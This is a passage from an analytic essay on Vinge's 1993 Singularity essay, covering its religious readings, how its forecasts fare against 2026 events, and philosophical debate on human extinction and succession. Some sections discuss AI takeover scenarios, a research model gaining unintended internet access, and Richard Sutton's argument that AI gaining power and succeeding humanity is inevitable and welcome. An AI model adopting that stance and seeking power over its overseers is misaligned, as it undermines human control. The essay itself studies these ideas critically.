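Williams begins his review with paperback adventure novels in which teenagers cross an America whose people have mysteriously vanished and gone to heaven. The survivors in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* face a similar scene, but they have no scripture with which to interpret it.

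Raulerson decides that the missing people must have transcended, and in the *Introduction* to *Singularities* he suggests two ways they might have done so. Perhaps they turned their minds into software and beamed themselves into space, or evolved into "some sort of bodiless universal mind". He offers these ideas lightly, but neither is in the speech he quotes from the novel, which mentions goals and striving but not giving up bodies. His additions bring the story closer to Geraci's pattern, in which people escape their bodies and enter a higher world.

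Phillip Stephens's master's thesis, *The Technological Singularity* (2015), gives nearly the same account and describes humanity shedding its material existence "like dead skin". Both writers treat people's absence from the planet as a sign that they found something better than being human, but their absence alone does not establish this.

Stephens is more cautious about the Singularity outside fiction. He contrasts Vinge with Kurzweil, whom he calls a messianic figure, and praises novelists who treat the idea as an "elastic metaphor" for the hopes and anxieties of their time. An empty planet can express both hope and dread, so a novelist doesn't have to decide what happened. Vinge's NASA talk was about his listeners' own future, so they could not leave that question open.

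Damien Broderick was less willing to say what would follow the Singularity. In "Terrible Angels" (2012), his survey of the Singularity in science fiction, he considers the possibility that the future is opaque, with "no knowable Chernobyl or Fukushima Daiichi to deplore in advance". If so, a novelist has no better grounds for describing a disaster than for describing a heaven. His title echoes Rilke's line that every angel is terrifying. In the same poem, Rilke says people admire beauty because it calmly disdains to destroy them. The stay-behinds in Vinge's essay have to hope for something similar from their successors.

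Other readers also explained the pair without dividing people into the saved and the lost. An article in the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010) observed that enthusiasts tend to feel ecstasy and terror together, as in Edmund Burke's description of the sublime. In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* (2007), Geraci had written that science fiction characters feel both fear of and attraction to intelligent machines. He drew on the theologian Rudolf Otto, who thought that people respond to the holy with both feelings. This account suits Vinge's essay better than the Rapture does, since Vinge saw the same future in two ways and had both reactions himself. But it explains only how people feel about a very powerful mind, not what such a mind would do.

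### The essay beside the pattern

Vinge barely figures in Geraci's article, and he would have been an awkward example.

| Feature | Moravec and Kurzweil, according to Geraci | Vinge in 1993 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mind valued above body | Yes | Hardly; amplification builds on the living brain |
| Alienation from human limits | Strong | Some; he distrusts human instincts and wants a longer life |
| A new world | Cyberspace | Yes, "a place unending" |
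| New bodies | Robotic, then virtual | None promised; the self becomes unstable |
| A certain and good ending | Yes | No; the Singularity is certain only if it is possible, and may be "pretty bad" |

Vinge's essay has no last judgment of how people have lived. If an elite pulls ahead, it does so by getting the best intelligence amplifiers first. Vinge thought everyone, believers and sceptics alike, might be absorbed together into an Internet that had become a superhuman intelligence, and that this could be a nightmare.

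Cole-Turner credits Vinge as one of the few who saw the danger. He calls Vinge's view the most obvious secular counterpart to Lindsey's, because the superhuman minds in the essay may or may not be benevolent, though he thinks science fiction about warring superhuman civilisations is even closer to Lindsey. The comparison with Vinge is misleading, because Lindsey was certain how things would end. He expected the Rapture, then seven years ending in war and chaos, then Christ's return, a thousand years of peace, and a new heaven and earth. He also promised readers that they would have better bodies and still recognise one another. In Vinge's best case, a person who became great enough to live for ever might no longer feel any sympathy for the earlier self who had wanted to.

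The religious echoes are stronger in Vinge's language. He wrote that the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye", and Paul told the Corinthians that they would be changed in the twinkling of an eye. Vinge's happy dream of truly knowing one another also resembles Paul's promise in the same letter that believers will know as they are known. These similarities may be accidents of English idiom, but Vinge chose to end the essay with a sentence about God.

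Vinge borrowed Dyson's definition of God as any mind that has grown too great for people to comprehend. Cole-Turner says that Kurzweil's godlike intelligence arrives at the end of the cosmic process and is as much an effect as a cause, and the same is true of Dyson's God. It did not create the people who fail to understand it, and it has promised them nothing. The definition also does not require God to be good, so a mind that had exterminated humanity would qualify, as would one that humans had become.

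### What a resemblance can show

In May 2011, on the eve of a day that some Christians had set for the Second Coming, First Things published *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common*, a piece on whether the Singularity was "merely a materialist version of the Rapture". The similarities it lists include belief in a specific moment of change and reliance on faith in things unseen.

This does not show that the Singularity won't happen. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and the age of the wish was no reason to expect failure. Geraci accepts the general point, since he thinks the religious promises matter to public life whether or not they are plausible. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), Lincoln Cannon argues that the Singularity is compatible with religious views but is not a religion.

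The resemblance is a reason to be careful about treating people's belief or disbelief in the Singularity as evidence. If many people would believe in it because it offers them immortality, the number of believers is poor evidence that it is coming. The same caution applies to people who enjoy prophecies of doom, and to sceptics who would be embarrassed to share a belief with Lindsey's readers. In each case, the solution is to examine the argument itself.

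Hughes quotes a list of differences that a defender of the Singularity had added to Wikipedia. According to the list, humans cause the event, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what they do, nobody takes revenge on unbelievers, and insiders get no privileges. Most of these points hold for Vinge's essay, although the elite he describes makes the last one doubtful. Hughes answers that most believers treat the technology as independent of human choice and assume that neither wars nor bans will stop it.

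*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places claims about the Singularity between the philosopher Karl Popper's categories of prophecy and technological prediction. A prophecy describes an event that people can do nothing to prevent, while a technological prediction specifies the steps that will produce a given result. Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen if it can is close to prophecy. His advice about setting the initial conditions is meant to be practical, but it falls short of a technological prediction because he could not say which actions were the right ones.

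Vinge gave dates and described what people would see if he was wrong, such as computer hardware that stopped improving. Lindsey also gave a date, suggesting that the events he predicted might happen within forty years or so of the founding of Israel in 1948. Cole-Turner points out that when such a period runs out, believers often keep believing and revise the schedule. A deadline is therefore a real test only for people who are prepared to give up the belief if the prediction fails.

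The comparison is more useful for explaining how readers interpreted Vinge's two outcomes. In Lindsey's story, disaster and salvation happen to different people. Readers who understand the Singularity this way need only decide which group they belong to. Those who expect to transcend can see extinction as a danger to somebody else, while those who find the promise of salvation ridiculous may remember only the threat. Neither kind of reader has much interest in Vinge's further idea that one change might save and destroy the same person.

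Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* keeps two outcomes but alters one of them. It sets Vinge's sentence about extinction beside a future overseen by "benevolent gods", a phrase Vinge used for Asimov's obedient robots. In his own best case, humans became the higher beings rather than being looked after by them.

The pattern explains less about Yudkowsky, who gave up his faith in a good Singularity because he found a mistake in his argument. Hughes calls the Singularity Institute's plan to build a friendly AI "messianic" and a form of magical thinking, but the institute worried that it might build the wrong kind of AI, and that worry is unusual in messianic belief.

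## 1993 to 2026: three of Vinge's claims against the record

Later events can test three of Vinge's claims: his date for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, his view that intelligence amplification (IA) would be an easier route to it than a machine mind, and his view that competition would keep anyone from stopping it. The hopeful half of his essay depends heavily on amplification. If amplified people reach superhuman intelligence first, humans become the new minds, but if machines do, humans have to rely on the kindness of minds that were never human. The date affects how long people have to prepare, and if the claim about competition is right, they can't simply choose not to build superhuman intelligence.

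### Two deadlines

Vinge gave two deadlines. In his abstract he wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023. Later in the essay he cited the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid ambiguity, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

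The abstract's deadline passed about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that did well in many professional exams but still made elementary mistakes. Nobody could say whether the "means" existed by then, because nobody knows how much hardware a superhuman mind needs or what program it should run. Vinge's calendar dates are easier to check, and they leave him four more years.

Vinge also described what people would notice as the Singularity approached. Critics of machine intelligence would get good press until hardware matched the brain. Self-aware machines would come some time after that, because the software would take many false starts. Meanwhile, automation would take over more and more skilled jobs, radical ideas would catch on in months instead of decades, and the idea of the Singularity would become commonplace. Much of this sounds familiar in 2026, but it is weak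 evidence that a Singularity is close, since very useful AI that never surpassed people would produce most of the same signs.

### What counts as greater than human

In 2026 AI solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in six papers described in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026). An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard the logic problem 3-SAT is. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that Claude did this with no human input.

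AI has also taken over some of its own development. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

Whether this fulfils the forecast depends on what "greater than human" means. If it means beating everyone at a single mental task, the forecast was trivial, because calculators had done that long before 1993. AI did meet the standard within Vinge's window if beating everyone at some of the hardest creative work is enough. I. J. Good's definition, which Vinge quotes, is much stricter. It requires an ultraintelligent machine to surpass any person at every intellectual activity, so one clear failure is enough to miss it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the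 better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for chance.

However, Good's standard is too strict for Vinge's purposes. A mind could take over nearly all research and end the human era even if it judged poetry poorly. Vinge's argument depends on greater minds starting to drive progress, including progress towards still greater minds, so that progress speeds up.

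The evidence on this claim is mixed. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic rose very quickly. But *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). Both statements could be true if the help was large but only kept progress at its usual rate.

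People can also still follow what the machines find. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The researchers may have had AI help, but they behaved more like Vinge's Mark Twain, who could catch up if someone explained, than like his goldfish, which could not. This suggests that the machines are faster and better read than people, but do not yet have the strong superhumanity that Vinge thought would be better in kind.

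If superhuman mathematics is enough to fulfill Vinge's prediction, his date was right, which is impressive for a forecast he based mainly on a trend in hardware. The stricter test, a runaway that ends the human era, has not been met, but his forecast extends to 2030.

### Chess after the engines improved

Vinge proposed chess teams of a person and a computer in 1993, when programs already beat almost everyone. He wanted to know whether a person could use that power "to get something even better". He had put such teams in *The Peace War* nine years earlier. Garry Kasparov tried the idea in June 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, each using a computer, and drew the match 3–3.

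From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments let people enter with any mixture of humans and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* describes one in which the finalists were three grandmasters, with computers and human helpers, and an outsider called ZackS. ZackS turned out to be two American amateurs skilled with chess software, and they won. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that human-machine teams consistently won these events, although programs alone were already better than any person. The second tournament looks like an exception, because the chess computer Hydra won it.

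The teams were less dominant than the list of winners suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the tournaments with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. It evaluates their moves with Stockfish 4, a later and stronger program. The teams produced 85 of the 100 best scores for choosing the move Stockfish ranked first, but they did slightly worse than the computers on two measures of how much their errors weakened their positions.

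A human-led team still won a two-month chess event with thirty entrants in 2014, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). In a 2017 tournament, a program came first and the best human-led team came third.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, provides later evidence. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he became the 32nd world champion. In 1996 he had won a strong tournament with nine more wins than losses. In the world final his margin was two, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In another game he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a single pawn, as part of a plan too slow for an engine to detect. He had to abandon the plan because its next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules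 allow a draw after fifty.

The following final lasted almost three years. Seventeen people played 136 games, and 126 were draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). The other ten were wins against a former champion who died during the event. Ten players shared the title, and the organisers could find only fifteen qualified people willing to play in the next final.

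These draws don't prove that the humans contributed nothing, because everyone had similar engines and chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough. But a player whose judgement can no longer change the result has little to gain from being amplified.

### When the person is the weaker partner

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated chess teams to study how a team can work out which partner to trust at each move, and how much knowledge of chess this takes. They paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a separate opponent, and its score was its wins plus half its draws, divided by 1,000.

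When the partners were about equally strong, Maia scored 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. With a powerful chess engine as manager, the team scored about 0.50. A manager that started with no built-in chess knowledge and learned from results which partner to use in which positions scored 0.54. An "oracle" that could simulate both partners and the opponent scored 0.80.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions. The engine and the trained manager became less useful as the gap between the partners grew, and in the more lopsided teams only the oracle still beat Leela playing alone. The weaker partner occasionally suggested good moves, but a manager without the oracle's foresight couldn't identify them. This is a problem for an amplified human, who is both the weaker partner and the manager.

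Experiments with real people show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the tasks were very different, the paper compared results using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

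The average combines two very different results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the two together with 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Humans made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

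The same researchers have since had AI agents repeat the analysis for generative AI. The agents search for studies, read them, extract the numbers and repeat the process as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35.

The shortfall is less certain than the gain because only 171 of the results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. But they included only peer-reviewed work, which usually tests outdated models, so today's AI would probably outperform its human partners by a wider margin.

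Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which is the best hope for Vinge's idea. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes how human skill moved in this direction as engines improved. Skill at chess mattered less, and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning engines mattered more. But tuning an engine is mental work too, and a better AI may take it over. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a human contribution can become neutral or harmful as the machine improves, and that requiring human approval for every action might slow science without making it more reliable.

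Vinge was right that intelligence amplification would be an easy way to start. For some years, a person with a chess program could beat both the best people and most programs. But he wrongly thought machines would be held back until their builders worked out what people really are. The builders of the chess program Leela gave it the rules and let it practise, without showing it any human games.

### Ten bits per second

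A closer connection to the brain might remove some of these limits, and engineers now have devices whose data rates can be compared with the two Vinge gave in 1993.

By January 2026, 21 people were using implants from the company Neuralink, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Able-bodied people typically control a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, and several participants had gone faster. One passed 10 bits per second in his first week and used the implant to feed himself with a robot. *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) gives a theoretical peak of about 61 bits per second for electrodes on the scalp that detect which of 40 targets a person is looking at. This figure counts only the 0.04 seconds of stimulation for each choice, not the time taken to move the eyes. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits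 per second for an implant on the company's own benchmark.

| Connection | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Vinge's link for stroke patients | 100 |
| Vinge's optic-nerve link | about 1,000,000 |
| Fastest Neuralink users, from Tesla North | over 10 |
| Scalp electrodes, theoretical peak | about 61 |
| Paradromics implant, on a benchmark | over 200 |

The hardware may therefore have passed Vinge's lower figure, but a fast device doesn't give its user more to communicate. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, draws on a survey of typing, movement, perception and memory in which people's useful output was about 10 bits per second whatever they were doing. This figure counts only choices that affect the result, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. Better electrodes can bypass a damaged nerve and reduce errors, but they can't make someone decide faster what to write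 next. Jiang allows that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that these measurements miss.

The comparison with Vinge's higher figure is looser because his optic-nerve link would carry information into the brain, while the recent figures are for information coming out. Even so, a person sending 10 bits per second would need about 28 hours to send what Vinge's link could carry in one second.

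This matters for the best case in his essay, where minds merge through very fast connections and might tell self from other by the speed of the link. Machines that exchange millions of bits per second would have good reason to treat a person who sends ten as a separate mind, even if the electrodes were excellent. To merge as an equal, the person would probably need a different brain as well as a better connection.

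### Pauses and promises

Vinge expected competition to keep the work going despite people's fears. In 2026 OpenAI, one of the leading companies, briefly paused some of its work twice. Axios (August 2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, reported a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Then, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, says it now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

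A company in a race can evidently stop when something alarms it, even if its rivals carry on. This counts against the crudest version of Vinge's claim, in which competition never lets anyone pause. But a company loses little ground by stopping for eleven days, and OpenAI used the time to make continuing safer. A company that stopped for a year would lose its place, because its rivals are so close. Anthropic's model found its algorithm against the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, and OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. This is one of the complaints in a statement that The Next Web (November 2026) covers in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

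Governments have tried to set shared rules. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explain in *What's In A Name?* Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps might make the AI race safer, but they don't require anyone to drop out of it.

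Britain wants a broader agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is close to the runaway Vinge described. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it in 2027 as president of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. An agreement among G20 members would avoid the weakness Vinge saw in one country's law, but the compact is still only a proposal.

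Neither agreement fully tests Vinge's claim, because he was writing about governments "in deadly fear" of the technology. Governments that afraid would presumably try to stop the work, not just supervise it. The record of 2026 shows that competition can continue despite considerable worry, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the major powers were frightened enough to act together.

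### What would count against the claim

Vinge's wording makes this claim hard to refute. He wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, and he attached no deadline to that sentence. If the Singularity never came, a defender could say that it had been impossible. A slowdown caused by a war, a shortage of chips or methods that stopped working wouldn't refute him either, because none of these involves anyone choosing to give up an advantage.

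The best evidence against Vinge would be a step that developers clearly could have taken but didn't. For example, the leading American and Chinese laboratories might agree never to let AI direct more than a fixed share of AI research, under an agreement that inspectors could verify. If the limit held for ten years even though any of the laboratories could have gained by cheating, and nobody outside the agreement overtook them, Vinge would have been wrong that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". A national ban that drove the work abroad would support him, as would a treaty that collapsed as soon as one side pulled ahead.

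Weaker evidence could come much sooner. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If an auditor then objected to a profitable new model, its developer held it back, and competitors chose not to exploit the delay, that would be a small sign that fear can outweigh the advantage of being first.

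## 2010 to 2026: whether being succeeded counts as extinction

Vinge hoped that humans would become "their own successors", but the phrase leaves open whether humanity would still exist afterwards. A successor usually replaces somebody else, but "their own" suggests that nobody has gone. For a long time few philosophers studied the question. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) says that philosophers began to explore a range of views on the ethics of human extinction only around 2015.

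Whether being succeeded counts as extinction depends largely on how "humanity" is defined. A narrow definition covers only the species *Homo sapiens*. Nick Bostrom has used a much broader definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, combines Bostrom's definition with a minimal account of extinction, on which humanity has gone extinct if it once existed and has no members at some later time. Together, these imply that humanity would survive even if a superintelligent machine, such as Bostrom's giant calculator, killed everyone on Earth.

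Few people would accept that result, but it is hard to say which part of the definition to change. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that what people take humanity to mean depends on what they value about humans. Somebody who mainly values scientific understanding might be content to leave the world to machines that do science better, while somebody who values human families would not.

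### Terminal, final and normative extinction

The philosopher and historian Émile Torres traces the idea of extinction from ancient Greece to the present in a long book, *Human Extinction* (2024). Torres distinguishes at least six kinds, and Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines the three that matter most for AI:

- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns.
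- **Final extinction:** Terminal extinction occurs, and humanity has no successors to take its place.
- **Normative extinction:** Humanity has successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have.

A fourth kind, premature extinction, comes up in Futures Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller*. It means that humanity ends before it has achieved something important.

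Torres gives an example in which genetic engineers create a new species of "posthumans" within a generation or two. The posthumans don't age and may connect their brains to the internet. Eventually the last ordinary humans die. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the posthumans remain.

In another example, somebody tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. This is normative extinction for anyone who thinks humanity's successors ought to do more than make paperclips, but it isn't final extinction either, since the AI is still there. Being replaced by machines that behaved exactly like people but had no conscious experiences would also be normative extinction, at least for those who think nothing has value without consciousness.

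The weak point in these definitions is the word "successor". Torres says a successor is anything that comes after us. Taken literally, that would include rats living in the ruins after a plague, so final extinction would almost never happen. The definition works better if successors have to take over something humans did, such as running a civilisation. But then somebody has to decide which human activities matter, and that is the sort of judgement the third category was meant to contain.

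### Four of Vinge's futures

The table classifies four futures from Vinge's 1993 essay. Its last column applies Bostrom's 2002 test of whether intelligent life from Earth has lost most of its potential. Vinge left some details open, so the classifications are based on the assumptions that superhuman minds exist in all four futures and that unaltered humans survive only in the third.

| Future | Terminal? | Final? | Normative? | Lost potential? |
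| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All humans dead | Yes | No | Depends on what the surviving minds are like | Only if those minds achieve little of value |
| Human-level minds as components of larger ones | Yes | No | Yes, if successors ought to choose their own aims | Perhaps not, if the larger minds flourish |
| Protected stay-behinds | No | No | No, because humans are still alive | No, if their successors flourish |
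| All humans grown into superhuman minds | Yes | No | Only if they lost something essential on the way | No, and Bostrom might call it a success |

The first and last futures have the same entries in the first two columns, although machines may have killed eight billion people in the first, while in the last eight billion people have got what Vinge wanted for himself. Torres's categories describe who exists afterwards but not how the change came about, so they can't separate the two futures without a judgement about the successors. Whether anybody died in the last future depends on whether a person survives enormous growth, a question Vinge discussed with Kevin Kelly.

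The second row shows a problem with counting only potential. Vinge suggested that a future of human-level components might be scarier than extinction, yet it could pass Bostrom's test if the larger minds made great discoveries and enjoyed them. Bostrom could object that such a world is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. But that objection would be about the value the whole civilisation had missed, and the components' misery or servitude would matter only as part of that total.

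Bostrom's definition would count it as a disaster if the successors all vanished and those who stayed behind lived on contentedly for a million years without ever advancing, but not if those who stayed behind vanished and the successors flourished.

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined humanity surviving for another ten million years at a steady population of about five billion, with lives of a hundred years. That makes 500 trillion people, all of them human, so on Sagan's figures the survival of the species matters a great deal. Some later writers estimated that at least 10^58 digital people could live in computer simulations across the reachable universe. The eight billion people alive today are less than one part in 10^48 of that number, and almost everyone in the total is a successor. Anyone who adds up value in this way has an overwhelming reason to prevent final extinction, but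 very little reason to mind terminal extinction as long as it comes after the successors are established.

### The process and the state

Torres addresses the missing question of how humanity ends by drawing a second distinction, between Going Extinct and Being Extinct. Going Extinct is the process, including any suffering and early death. Being Extinct is the state that follows, and philosophers disagree about how to judge it.

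On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out is bad. If everybody freely decided not to have children and the last people died peacefully of old age, nothing bad would have happened. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because there would be no more art, science or happy people. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, since only the war that kills everyone takes away the whole future. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct would be better than humanity's continued existence, although most people who hold these views also condemn killing anyone to bring extinction about.

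Successors change the further-loss argument more than the others. If machines continue science and art, those things are not lost, and a further-loss theorist may regret little about humanity's disappearance except the killing. Torres says that under the broader definitions, a machine's murder of all humans would be more like genocide than "omnicide", the murder of everyone.

This is why Torres distrusts people who say they oppose human extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI". Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Torres argues that some prominent signatories feared only final and normative extinction and would have welcomed the end of *Homo sapiens* if the right beings replaced it. Since most people understand "human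 extinction" to mean the end of the species, Torres counts willingness to replace the species as a form of pro-extinctionism.

The ambiguity made little practical difference to that statement. If an AI killed everyone next year to make paperclips, people using either the narrow or the broad definition would condemn it. They would disagree only if the successors were good.

Torres also infers rather quickly that people who want posthumans want humans gone. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Torres quotes, wrote that reaching humanity's full potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". He didn't say that anyone who declined should die out. Torres links the two wishes by predicting that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world ruled by posthumans. The fear is reasonable, and Vinge's stay-behinds would have cause to share it, but someone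 who disagrees with the prediction can favour posthumans without favouring human extinction.

Torres's own position complicates the objection further. Torres rejects pro-extinctionism and, with some qualifications, holds an equivalence view. On that view, it would be hard to condemn a succession in which everybody changed willingly and nobody suffered or died early. Torres has some sympathy for a further-loss view called humanism, which might give grounds for objecting even to that kind of succession. Otherwise, the case against succession has to be that it won't happen so gently.

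It may also be hard to tell whether people were willing. Torres imagines a superintelligence persuading everyone that it is wrong to have children, after which humanity dies out over 120 years. If the machine uses good arguments, an equivalence theorist has no objection. But people would be judging the arguments of a mind far more capable than theirs, as the masters do in Vinge's thought experiment when their prisoner offers "helpful advice".

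### Sutton's case for succession

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks people should welcome succession. He gave his argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
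3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". This is close to Vinge's argument that competition makes the Singularity unavoidable, and it leaves the same uncertainty about what frightened governments could do together. The fourth step is also open to doubt, because the most intelligent people are often not the most powerful. But the gap between humans and other animals is a better guide if superintelligence is as far above people as Vinge expected.

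Even if every step of Sutton's argument is right, its conclusion is weaker than it seems. The successors he describes may be augmented humans, so the argument doesn't show whether to expect the outcome Vinge hoped for or a machine takeover. Losing power also doesn't mean dying out. Chimpanzees lost any chance of running the planet long ago and still exist, though they are endangered.

Sutton accepts that inevitability doesn't make succession good. He told Patel that the possible futures include bad ones, although NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports him calling the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good". He argues that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that building new ones would be a triumph of that effort. He also sees succession as a new stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Living things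 copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and change their own construction. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he says people should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton says that whether people regard the new minds as part of humanity is "our choice". They can call the machines their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or call them strangers and be horrified. He may be right that people can choose the word, since nothing in biology settles whether a machine can be somebody's child, but their choice wouldn't make the machines any kinder. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would be happy to hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were relatives.

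Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who controls governments or nuclear weapons, and that people who think the present is "pretty bad" will be more open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was on offer. That seems a decisive objection to welcoming change in general, but it does not address Sutton's better point, that it is "kind of aggressive" for one group to insist on how the whole future should go, because others will want something else and fight about it.

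Patel suggested that parents avoid this problem. They don't plan their children's careers, but they do try to raise them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values, and Patel said that parents manage without them. Sutton then added a condition he called very important, that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

That condition is hard to reconcile with his four steps, because nobody can volunteer for something they can't refuse. Perhaps Sutton means that each person should be free to decline enhancement. Those who declined would be stay-behinds, able to keep their bodies and brains but not to choose whether they remained the leading intelligence.

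Sutton wants to avoid centralised control of AI for similar reasons. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he thinks that both human and AI flourishing come from "decentralized cooperation". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that he warns that systems held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as humanity's successors. The moral objection has force if such systems have experiences and wishes. It also counts against the willing slave that Vinge called a wonderful dream. But cooperation usually depends on each side having something the other wants, and Sutton predicts in his fourth step that humans will have less and less to offer.

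In the same conversation with Patel, Sutton described a danger to the successors. An AI with more computing power might send out a copy of itself to study a new subject, then incorporate what the copy had learned into its own mind. That information could contain viruses or hidden goals, and Sutton warned that "it could be your destruction rather than your increment in knowledge". Vinge had asked in 1993 what happens when minds can copy and merge pieces of themselves. Sutton's answer suggests that an AI could also be succeeded if it took in such information believing it was only adding to itself.

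### Successors worth having

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, is more selective than Sutton about what should come next. He calls it a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people ought to be glad to let it decide the future of life. Its traits should include consciousness and the ability to keep developing new powers. Torres's category of normative extinction covers successors that lack traits they should have, and Faggella proposes what those traits are.

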